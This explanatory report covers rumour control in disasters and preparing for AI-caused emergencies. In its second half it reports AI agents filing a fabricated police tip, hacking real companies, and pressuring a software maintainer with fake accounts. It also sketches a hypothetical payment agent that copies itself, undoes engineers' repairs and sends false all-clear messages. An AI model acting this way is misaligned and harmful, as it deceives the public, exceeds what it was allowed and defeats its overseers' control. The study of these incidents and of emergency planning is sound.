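Officials have to notice a rumour before they can answer it. WNYC Studios' *American Emergency* describes FEMA's response centre during Helene, where every television network was on screen and some staff wrote on whiteboards while others monitored social media. People can't read every post this way. At five seconds each, one person would need nearly 15,000 hours to read the 10.6 million tweets that Starbird and colleagues collected after the Boston Marathon bombing.

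Software can group posts that make the same claim, count them and show which groups are growing. Researchers used one such tool, SMART, to measure and map the Southport rumours. This is good evidence that software can describe a rumour that people already know is important, but picking that rumour out from all the others on the first evening is harder.

Suppose 200 rumours circulate in a day and 4 of them will do harm. A tool that flags 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 10 per cent of the rest would raise about 23 alerts, fewer than 4 of them for harmful rumours. If officials publicly denied all 23, they would introduce many people to rumours that were about to disappear. Someone still has to judge which rumours could change what people do. A rumour that a bridge is closed should probably rank above a more popular one about weather weapons.

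### Talking people out of a false belief

DebunkBot is a chatbot that argues with people about conspiracy theories. Its makers, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, asked about 2,000 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. A language model then replied to those reasons in a short conversation. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, so a person who began 80 per cent sure would end at about 64 per cent. The effect lasted at least two months, even though such beliefs are thought to be hard to change.

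In follow-up work, the effect disappeared when the model tried to persuade people without factual counterevidence. This suggests that the effect depended on factual claims, but not that those claims had to be true.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested whether such conversations also teach people to spot falsehoods for themselves. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They discussed each item with a chatbot that could search the web, judged it again, and then judged new items alone.

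With the chatbot's help, participants' accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points, but they did not become better at judging items without it. When they judged new items unaided just after using the chatbot, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points, which could have been chance.

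People seem to have learned no lasting skill. It is less certain that the chatbot made them worse, because everybody in the study used it. People who took the same test for four weeks without it might also have done worse as they tired or lost interest, and Rani and colleagues mention fatigue as a possible cause. If people do come to depend on a chatbot, though, that would be a problem in a hurricane, because the storm may cut off their internet.

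The way the chatbot talks may affect how well people do without its help. People did better before getting help if their conversations had included guided questions, and worse if the chatbot had given the answer at the start. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. Even if the questions did help, a resident near a wildfire needs the answer first.

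### Notes and chatbots under the post

A correction attached to a rumour reaches people who would never visit a rumour-control page. X shows a community note only after enough raters who usually disagree have found it helpful. This requirement guards against one-sided notes but delays their appearance. Beaty writes that notes seem to reduce the sharing of misinformation but often come after a post has peaked.

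X has also allowed AI programs to write notes since 2025, though people still rate the notes. This saves time on writing but not on waiting for raters to agree.

When users tag a chatbot under a post, it replies within seconds, without anyone's approval. The reply can be wrong, as Grok's was about the tsunami warning in Hawaii. During the Israel–Iran war, Grok's replies about the fake airport video relied heavily on the volunteers' note once it was available. Chatbots can spread a human correction quickly, but may be much less useful before one exists.

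### When nobody knows the truth yet

The dialogue experiments used claims whose truth was already known. Rani and colleagues took headlines from a collection labelled real or fake, tried the chatbot on 55 of them, and removed the 6 it misjudged. This was a reasonable way to test whether a correct chatbot teaches people anything, but nobody can screen out the hard cases during an emergency.

Participants who started out wrong changed their minds in 81 per cent of conversations. The study left out 6 items on which the same chatbot would have argued for the wrong answer, so the results can't show how many people would have followed it on those items.

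The chatbot also depended on what other people had published. In a small trial before the study, the version Rani and colleagues chose got everything right when it could search the web and see the pictures. Without the search, its accuracy fell to about 43 per cent. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current models are much better at reasoning about evidence. But in the first half-hour of a chemical leak, a search may return only the rumour.

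The rumour may also be true. Someone who writes that the fire has crossed the highway may be the first person to see it, and a chatbot designed to talk people out of their beliefs would falsely reassure that person. While the facts are unknown, the chatbot should report what officials have confirmed and when, say when the next update is due, and advise whatever is safe whether or not the rumour is true. For a fire, that could mean packing the car while waiting.

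Participants in the study also had more time than people in an emergency would. They were safe at home, were paid to take part, and exchanged about nine rounds of messages with the chatbot per headline. People deciding whether to evacuate have little reason to spend that long discussing a rumour.

Disaster relief suits these conversations much better. After the 2023 Maui wildfires, Bittle reports, some accounts claimed that FEMA would seize the homes of people who applied for aid, which frightened a community with a long history of losing land. FEMA knows its own rules, applicants have weeks to decide, and each person may have different reasons for distrust, which is the situation DebunkBot was built for. It is unclear whether someone with that fear would talk to a FEMA chatbot. One run by a local charity might do better, but nobody seems to have tried either.

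### What a faster correction is worth

Beaty reports that half of all engagement with a viral post can come within two hours. As an illustration, suppose that the rate at which people see a post halves every two hours. The share of all views still to come after *t* hours is then

2^(−t/2)

A correction posted 30 minutes after a rumour appears comes before 84 per cent of the rumour's views. After two hours it comes before half of them, and after six hours before only 12.5 per cent.

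AI can shorten some, but not all, of the steps before a correction appears. The times below are invented, except for the 90 minutes for finding the facts, which is about how long the bridge in Lancaster stayed closed.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the rumour | 2 hours | 10 minutes |
| Finding out the facts | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Writing the correction | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
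| Getting official approval | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Posting it on every platform | 1 hour | 5 minutes |
| Total | 6 hours | 2 hours 46 minutes |
| Views still to come | 12.5% | 38% |

AI triples the share of a rumour's views that could come after the correction is published. Nearly all the remaining delay comes from finding the facts and getting approval. A language model can't inspect a bridge, although it might find a camera that shows one, and it can't take responsibility for a statement. An agency's managers could cut approval to ten minutes, without better software, by deciding in advance who may sign off which kinds of correction. That would raise the share of views that come after the correction to 51 per cent.

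A correction posted before someone sees a rumour may also fail to reach that person. If 5 per cent of the people who see a rumour also visit the rumour-control page, a correction posted there after 30 minutes reaches about 4 per cent of the views. A note added to the post itself after six hours appears in all of the remaining 12.5 per cent. In this example, putting the correction on the post reaches more views than publishing it five and a half hours sooner on a separate page.

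The formula describes a single post, but new posts can keep a rumour spreading. The blackout rumour was still growing when FEMA answered it on 16 November, two days after the fake Trump video appeared. By then the original post might already have received almost all its views, but the correction was still in time for people who saw the rumour in newer videos.

FEMA had known since September that the test behind that rumour was routine. It could also have expected misinformation, because a test in October 2023 had prompted a lot of it too, according to PolitiFact. Beaty recommends prebunking, or warning people about a likely falsehood before they encounter it, for fake alerts and exaggerated damage footage. Rani and colleagues note that prebunking requires guessing which tricks people will use, and that its protection often doesn't carry over to other tricks. Rumours about an alert test are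 among the easiest to predict, but nobody could have prebunked the bank outages.

Social media companies could also act before anyone knows the facts. ASIS International cites a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that found verified users were the worst spreaders of falsehoods about extreme weather, and that many were trying to make money from their posts. Beaty proposes that companies stop sharing revenue on fast-spreading, unverified posts during a crisis. An honest eyewitness would lose a few dollars but could still reach the same audience. The measure would not have stopped the accounts behind the blackout rumour from promoting cryptocurrency, since that money doesn't come from revenue sharing.

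### Corrections that go out of date

A correction that is true when officials publish it can be dangerous a few hours later. Suppose a rumour spreads at noon that a dam has failed. Engineers find the dam intact, and the county immediately says so. At three o'clock the dam does fail. If the rate of views of the denial halves every two hours, 35 per cent of the views are still to come, and people downstream will be reading that the dam is holding.

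AI can make this worse by multiplying copies. If the county has used it to put the denial on a dozen platforms in four languages, staff have 48 messages to withdraw. They can't withdraw the answers chatbots have already given or the screenshots in family group chats. Beaty suggests companies notify accounts that have viewed a false post. Companies could also notify people who saw an official correction that is no longer true, which would be much more urgent in the case of the dam.

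Officials can limit the damage by denying only what they know to be false. FEMA's statement that no secret emergency lay behind the test remained true despite the bank outages of 16 November, but a broader assurance that banking services were working normally would have been wrong that day. For the dam, a message such as "Engineers inspected the dam at 12:10 and found no damage; next update at 12:40" lets readers tell when it is out of date. A chatbot repeating the message can also pass on the inspection time, though it may leave it out.

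## An emergency caused by an AI system

An AI-caused emergency is a sudden threat to the public caused by an AI system's behaviour or failure. No AI system is known to have caused one on a mass scale. The closest evidence comes from small incidents with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) and from large failures of ordinary software and power grids. These events are a fair guide to how people would respond, but a much poorer guide to how soon anyone would warn them.

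### Small incidents, some of them found late

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 entered a fabricated tip in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the tip ended up in spam, for reasons the police did not explain, and never reached a detective.

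Anthropic had set the model to think up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. So the model may not have been trying to mislead an investigation, though a detective reading the tip could not have known that.

Anthropic found the tip 72 days later and told the police nine days after that. The police called the delay unacceptable. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this episode and others, some involving websites run by federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

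In a more serious set of incidents, Anthropic's models broke into three real companies during security tests because an outside firm had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that the first break-in happened in April, and that neither Anthropic nor the companies knew until the summer.

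The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) responded much faster. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking test. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and AISI told the public a week later. In the worst case, a model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. A follow-up by AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. AISI had deliberately switched off some safety filters and allowed internet access, so the rate of 10 in 122 doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

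None of these incidents put the public in danger. They matter here because, with an AI agent, the longest delay may come before anyone notices the hazard. Research on warnings mostly starts from a hazard that somebody has already noticed, such as a rising river.

### Five days in November 2026

Americans have already been through a week when many people thought AI was causing outages. The outages, which fed the rumour of a 90-day blackout, began with Microsoft's on 12 November 2026. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a technical problem at about 3:30 p.m. and stopped flights nationwide, according to its *Nationwide Ground Stop*. Airlines cancelled some 12,000 flights that day, according to *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards, 2026). The bank outages followed on 16 November.

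Officials took 18 days to give a full account of the ground stop. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) reported the White House's first statement. A day later, officials still could not name a cause, according to Political Wire's *‘Root Cause’ of Nationwide Ground Stop Is Unknown* (2026). NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) describes the testimony to Congress in which the details came out.

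| Date | What officials said about the cause |
|---|---|
| 13 November | There is no indication of a "nefarious act" |
| 14 November | Routers and network equipment seem to be involved |
| 16 November | The Homeland Security secretary suggests that AI is behind the week's failures |
| By 17 November | A flood of data destabilised old equipment, and the FAA is still looking for the root cause |
| 1 December | The trouble began on 21 October, when a contractor tried to install new equipment in Arkansas |

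In the third entry, Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI", meaning "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. He cited a contact in the technology industry whom he would not name. In the same interview, he said he was 98 per cent certain that there had been no cyberattack and that the incidents were unrelated. *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports the explanations from the FAA, Microsoft and Chase. None of them blamed AI, and Microsoft specifically denied that AI agents were involved.

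AI may have contributed indirectly. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, relays a newspaper report of what bank and National Security Agency sources had told Congress. They said AI models had found so many software weaknesses that organisations were rushing out repairs, which overloaded their systems. Even if that is right, people chose to install the repairs and there was no runaway program to switch off, so these outages were not AI-caused emergencies in the sense used here. The explanation also fits the ground stop poorly, because the contractor's work in Arkansas was part of a long-planned modernisation.

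Coincidence explains more clusters of internet outages than it seems to. In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), an analyst says that Downdetector, a site where people report faults, received nearly 6 million American reports that week, the most for a year. The previous 30 days had included only three major outages, compared with a typical five. If five outages fall at random in 30 days, an average week has 5 × 7 ÷ 30, or about 1.2, and the chance of three or more in any given week is about 11 per cent. Clusters like this one should therefore occur about six times a year without any common cause. A rush to install repairs would make them more frequent.

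People could not know any of this at the time. Many posted about hacking or what Walker calls an "AI agent doomsday", and some bought supplies. Generators sold out on Costco's website, according to *The Public Is Prepping for Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026). This was a mild response, given that a cabinet member had suggested on television that week that AI was behind the failures.

### CrowdStrike and the Iberian blackout

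Two earlier failures affected the public in much the same way as an emergency caused by an AI system could, though neither involved AI. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some American emergency call centres lost service. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. The company's chief executive did not publicly say that this wasn't a cyberattack until more than five hours after the update.

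Most of those affected queued, rebooked or went home. Airline staff in India wrote boarding passes by hand. A Belgian satirist posted a doctored picture of himself at CrowdStrike's office and claimed he had pushed out a small update on his first day, and many readers thought he was responsible. Criminals did more harm by offering fake repair tools to people who badly wanted to get their computers working again.

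The Iberian blackout was larger and lasted longer. At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025 the power grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds, and many homes had no electricity until late that night. Passers-by directed traffic. People walked for hours to get home, took food and water to passengers on stranded trains, and stood around car radios in the street to hear the news. Shops that could take only cash had long queues, and some sold out of batteries, candles and radios. Nearly all of this behaviour is familiar to disaster researchers from floods and hurricanes.

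Spain's prime minister did not address the country until about 6 p.m., and he could not yet say what had caused the blackout. By then a false story was circulating that the president of the European Commission had blamed a Russian cyberattack. News organisations also repeated a claim, attributed to Portugal's grid operator, that a rare atmospheric phenomenon was responsible, but the operator denied making it. Spain's government took seven weeks to publish its finding that excessive voltage had spread through the grid.

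Several people died at home, including a family in Galicia apparently poisoned by generator fumes. A warning against running generators indoors could have gone out in the first minutes, because it did not depend on knowing why the power had failed.

Both cases offer limited reassurance about public behaviour. Most people soon assumed the cause was an accident, and most of the effects ended within a day or two. Neither case shows how people would behave if they believed for a week that an AI system was still working against the engineers.

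### A declined card on a Friday evening

Suppose a company that handles card payments for a whole country uses an AI agent to maintain its software. At 5 p.m. on a Friday, the agent starts rejecting valid payments. Engineers cut off its access, but it has already copied itself to other machines, and the copies undo the engineers' repairs. At a pharmacy, a man tries to buy his mother's heart medicine and his card is declined. No AI agent is known to have done this to a payment system.

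People can see the smoke from a wildfire, but a declined card looks the same whether the cause is an empty account, a broken terminal or a national emergency. A shopper whose card is declined tries a second one. When the woman behind him has the same trouble, he has a social cue that the fault is wider, but neither of them has any reason to suspect AI.

In the Protective Action Decision Model, he next asks whether the threat is real and whether he needs to do anything. The answers here depend on the cause, whereas in a flood they would depend mostly on where he lives. If a software bug is responsible, the problem will probably be over by morning, and he can wait. If the agent is also altering account records, he should save a copy of his balance while he still can.

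Then he has to work out what to do, and the same advice can help or harm him depending on what has gone wrong.

| Advice | If a faulty update is the cause | If an agent is exploiting an old flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Install the latest update | Could break his phone too | Could protect it |
| Leave updates until tomorrow | Could protect his phone | Leaves the flaw open |
| Save a copy of your balance | Harmless | Useful |
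| Give nobody your password | Protects him from fraud | Protects him from fraud |

Officials who don't know the cause can still give the advice in the last two rows. They can also produce a message with all five parts of a complete warning:

> National Emergency Centre, 5:40 p.m. Friday: Card payments are failing across the country. We do not yet know why, or how long this will last. Emergency numbers are working. Pharmacies will supply prescriptions tonight and take payment later. Do not give your password to anyone who offers to restore your account. We will give the next update at 6:30 on national radio, even if we have nothing new.

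The promise about prescriptions does most to help the man at the counter, but the government can make it only if it already has an agreement with pharmacies. Like deposit insurance, the promise also takes away his reason to rush to a cash machine.

Much stays the same when the danger comes from an AI system. People will still need the same facts from a warning and ask their neighbours about it, and most will still help each other.

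### When the second source is an AI too

The man would probably look for confirmation on his phone, perhaps from an AI assistant. In a flood, the main worry is that the assistant's information is out of date. In this emergency, the assistant might run on the same model as the agent, in which case its answers about the agent would deserve little trust. The assistant might still be reliable, but he couldn't check. If he has heard a minister blame "super intelligence", he may reject a correct answer from an assistant that has nothing to do with the fault.

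The government or the company might also switch the assistant off as a precaution. That could be the right decision, but people would then look for information elsewhere. Suppose a million people would have asked the assistant that evening and one in ten calls a helpline instead. At 12 calls an hour each, 200 operators would need nearly 42 hours to answer those 100,000 calls. Whoever orders the shutdown of a popular assistant therefore needs a recorded message or a radio bulletin ready to go out at the same moment.

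The failing system could also send false messages itself, which would be a new problem. An agent with access to the payment company's app could falsely tell every customer that service was back to normal. Like Hawaii's false missile alert, the message would pass any check of its origin, because it would come through the company's real account. This is more plausible after the July test, in which a model invented people to put pressure on a stranger, and the Philadelphia tip, in which a model posed as a witness. But neither case was an attempt to mislead a whole country, and a crude malfunction would be more likely to send nonsense than a skilful lie.

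A sensible precaution is to announce beforehand that an all-clear on the company's app is valid only if someone outside the company confirms it through a channel the agent cannot reach.

### What the emergency plans cover

Existing proposals deal mainly with what happens before the public hears anything. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) consider cases where human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI. They found no agreement on the best early signs of such an event and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They want governments and developers to agree on definitions, rehearse escalating warnings, and consider making incident reporting compulsory.

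In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked how well the American government could detect and respond to threats from AI systems. In their main scenario, an AI company lets a model automate much of its research and loses control of it. Some employees are worried but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The proposed remedies include a hotline with trained staff, government inspectors inside the companies, regular drills and an emergency unit that would alert national security advisers.

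China has the most extensive written plans for AI emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Separate guidelines for generative AI services set four levels of severity and four phases, from prevention to recovery. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, propose that developers commit in advance to safety measures that take effect when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. They compare their focus to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. This focus is reasonable because preventing an emergency is better than escaping one, but people still need a means of escape if prevention fails.

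In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler describe China as the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. They argue that cyber plans are poorly suited to such a crisis because an AI agent can do harm without anyone breaching a system. They also want officials to work out in advance who may order an AI service to stop and what else would fail if it stopped.

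| Proposal | Noticing the emergency | Taking charge | Telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Shared criteria and better tests | Agreed steps for passing warnings up | Absent from the main recommendations |
| Wasil and colleagues | Inspectors, interviews and a hotline | An emergency unit and clearer agency roles | Absent from the ten recommendations |
| Zhang and colleagues | Regular tests for dangerous abilities | China's existing emergency system | Outside the two phases the proposal is built on |
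| Open Forum | Early contact with AI companies | Australia's existing crisis coordination body | No messages or channels proposed |

The last column is nearly empty. Several of the proposals improve communication between companies, agencies and governments, but none of these covers what to tell the man in the pharmacy, who would tell him, or how to reach him if his phone was useless. The planners may assume that ordinary emergency managers will handle this. Those managers have templates for fires and floods, but nobody seems to have published and tested one for an emergency caused by an AI system.

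The legal deadlines for reporting are also too long for the reports to serve as warnings. Zhang and colleagues describe a European code that gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. Companies can report sooner, but nearly everyone in Spain and Portugal had electricity again less than 24 hours after the blackout began. A report filed at the deadline would help investigators, but it would arrive too late to help people decide what to do that evening.

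Companies largely decide for themselves what to do within those limits. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about its security incidents, US congressman Greg Casar asked for the company's internal rules on when staff must alert its leaders, the people affected and the government.

### Whether to speak before the cause is known

Officials and companies have a good reason to keep quiet, because details can help attackers. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. An announcement could also help the agent itself, if it can read the news, by revealing which of its copies the engineers have found. Elite panic, the fear among leaders that the public will panic, is a bad reason to keep quiet, and the behaviour of people in Spain and Portugal gives little ground for it.

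Withholding facts can also do harm, as the false name in Southport showed. Officials did speak publicly in November 2026. According to *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026), President Trump told reporters "It's life". *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories* (Watford, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance said people need not build bunkers. The public got plenty of reassurance but very little explanation. Mullin did offer an explanation, but it made the lack of information worse because he lent official authority to a stranger's guess and then partly contradicted it.

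Officials can resolve much of the dispute by separating the information people need from the information attackers can use. Customers need to know that payments are failing and when the next update is due, but not which line of code is at fault. In all three outages, announcing the effects immediately and the causes only after engineers had confirmed them would have served the public well.

A conflict remains when the advice itself reveals the weakness. Criminals who see "Do not open your bank's app tonight" learn where to look. Suppose a million people use the app and, without a warning, 1 per cent of them (10,000 people) will lose money tonight. Suppose also that a warning would protect everyone who follows it but attract more attackers, so that 6 per cent of those who don't follow it lose money.

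| Share who follow the warning | People who lose money |
|---|---|
| No warning given | 10,000 |
| 70% | 18,000 |
| 80% | 12,000 |
| 90% | 6,000 |

With these invented numbers, the warning does more good than harm only if more than about 83 per cent of people follow it, and few phone warnings could be relied on to achieve that. The company would do better to disable the app first and explain afterwards, which protects people who never see the message. If it cannot disable the app, perhaps because the agent controls it, waiting an hour to arrange a warning on every channel could be better than sending a weak one now. The case for silence gets weaker as warnings can reach more people.

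None of this excuses a delay in telling the people directly affected. Philadelphia's police could have searched for the false tip on 28 September without telling the public.

### Radio and other fallback channels

Broadcast radio is the obvious fallback because a battery or car radio works without the internet, a bank or a phone mast, and one transmitter can reach a whole region. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal, radio kept reaching people as mobile masts ran out of backup power. People who listened together in the street also had something close to common knowledge, because each could see that the others were hearing the same broadcast. In the United States, FEMA provides backup equipment to 77 radio stations, which together can reach more than 90 per cent of the population.

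Radio also gives people a second source that is independent of their phones. A forger can clone an announcer's voice in minutes, but would need the station's own equipment or a network of powerful transmitters to broadcast it across a country on a national station's frequency. This protection has weakened because stations now run on networked computers. Sky News could not broadcast live for part of the morning of the CrowdStrike outage. Radio also stops being an independent source if the same AI software writes both the bulletin and the phone alert.

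A workable radio fallback needs a studio that staff can run by hand, a presenter reading from paper, and a way for officials to reach the studio without the public phone network. Listeners need a battery radio, which many households no longer own, and people who haven't been told which station to use won't find it quickly during a power cut. Governments that already send out leaflets asking people to keep three days of food could name the station in them.

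Older methods can fill some of the gaps. Sirens get everyone's attention but cannot be used to explain a payment failure. Printed notices are slow, though one on the pharmacy door would reach the people who need to know about prescriptions. Police officers can go door to door on a few streets but not across a country.

### Who should speak

The engineers at the company responsible usually know most about what has gone wrong, but their employer may face lawsuits, and the public knows it. After the November outages, the AI critic Gary Marcus told Lichtenberg that he doubted the companies were being fully candid. He had no proof, and the official explanations may well have been correct. But a company can expect similar doubts about anything it says about its own failure, especially if people suspect AI caused it.

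Mileti and Sorensen's advice to have several bodies give a warning together fits this case well. The emergency agency could tell people what to do without knowing the cause. A technical regulator could report on the cause, with the company's engineers present to answer questions. This fails if the regulator only repeats what the company has told it. Wasil and colleagues' inspectors would help, because the government would have somebody who had seen the system first-hand and did not work for its maker.

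In Britain, AISI would be a natural choice to explain a runaway AI agent to the public, but in July 2026 the runaway agents were in its own test. AISI detected them, contained them and published an account within a week. That was a better record than Anthropic's in Philadelphia, but AISI was still reporting on itself. A plan that names one expert body to speak to the public also needs to name a second, in case the first is responsible for the emergency.
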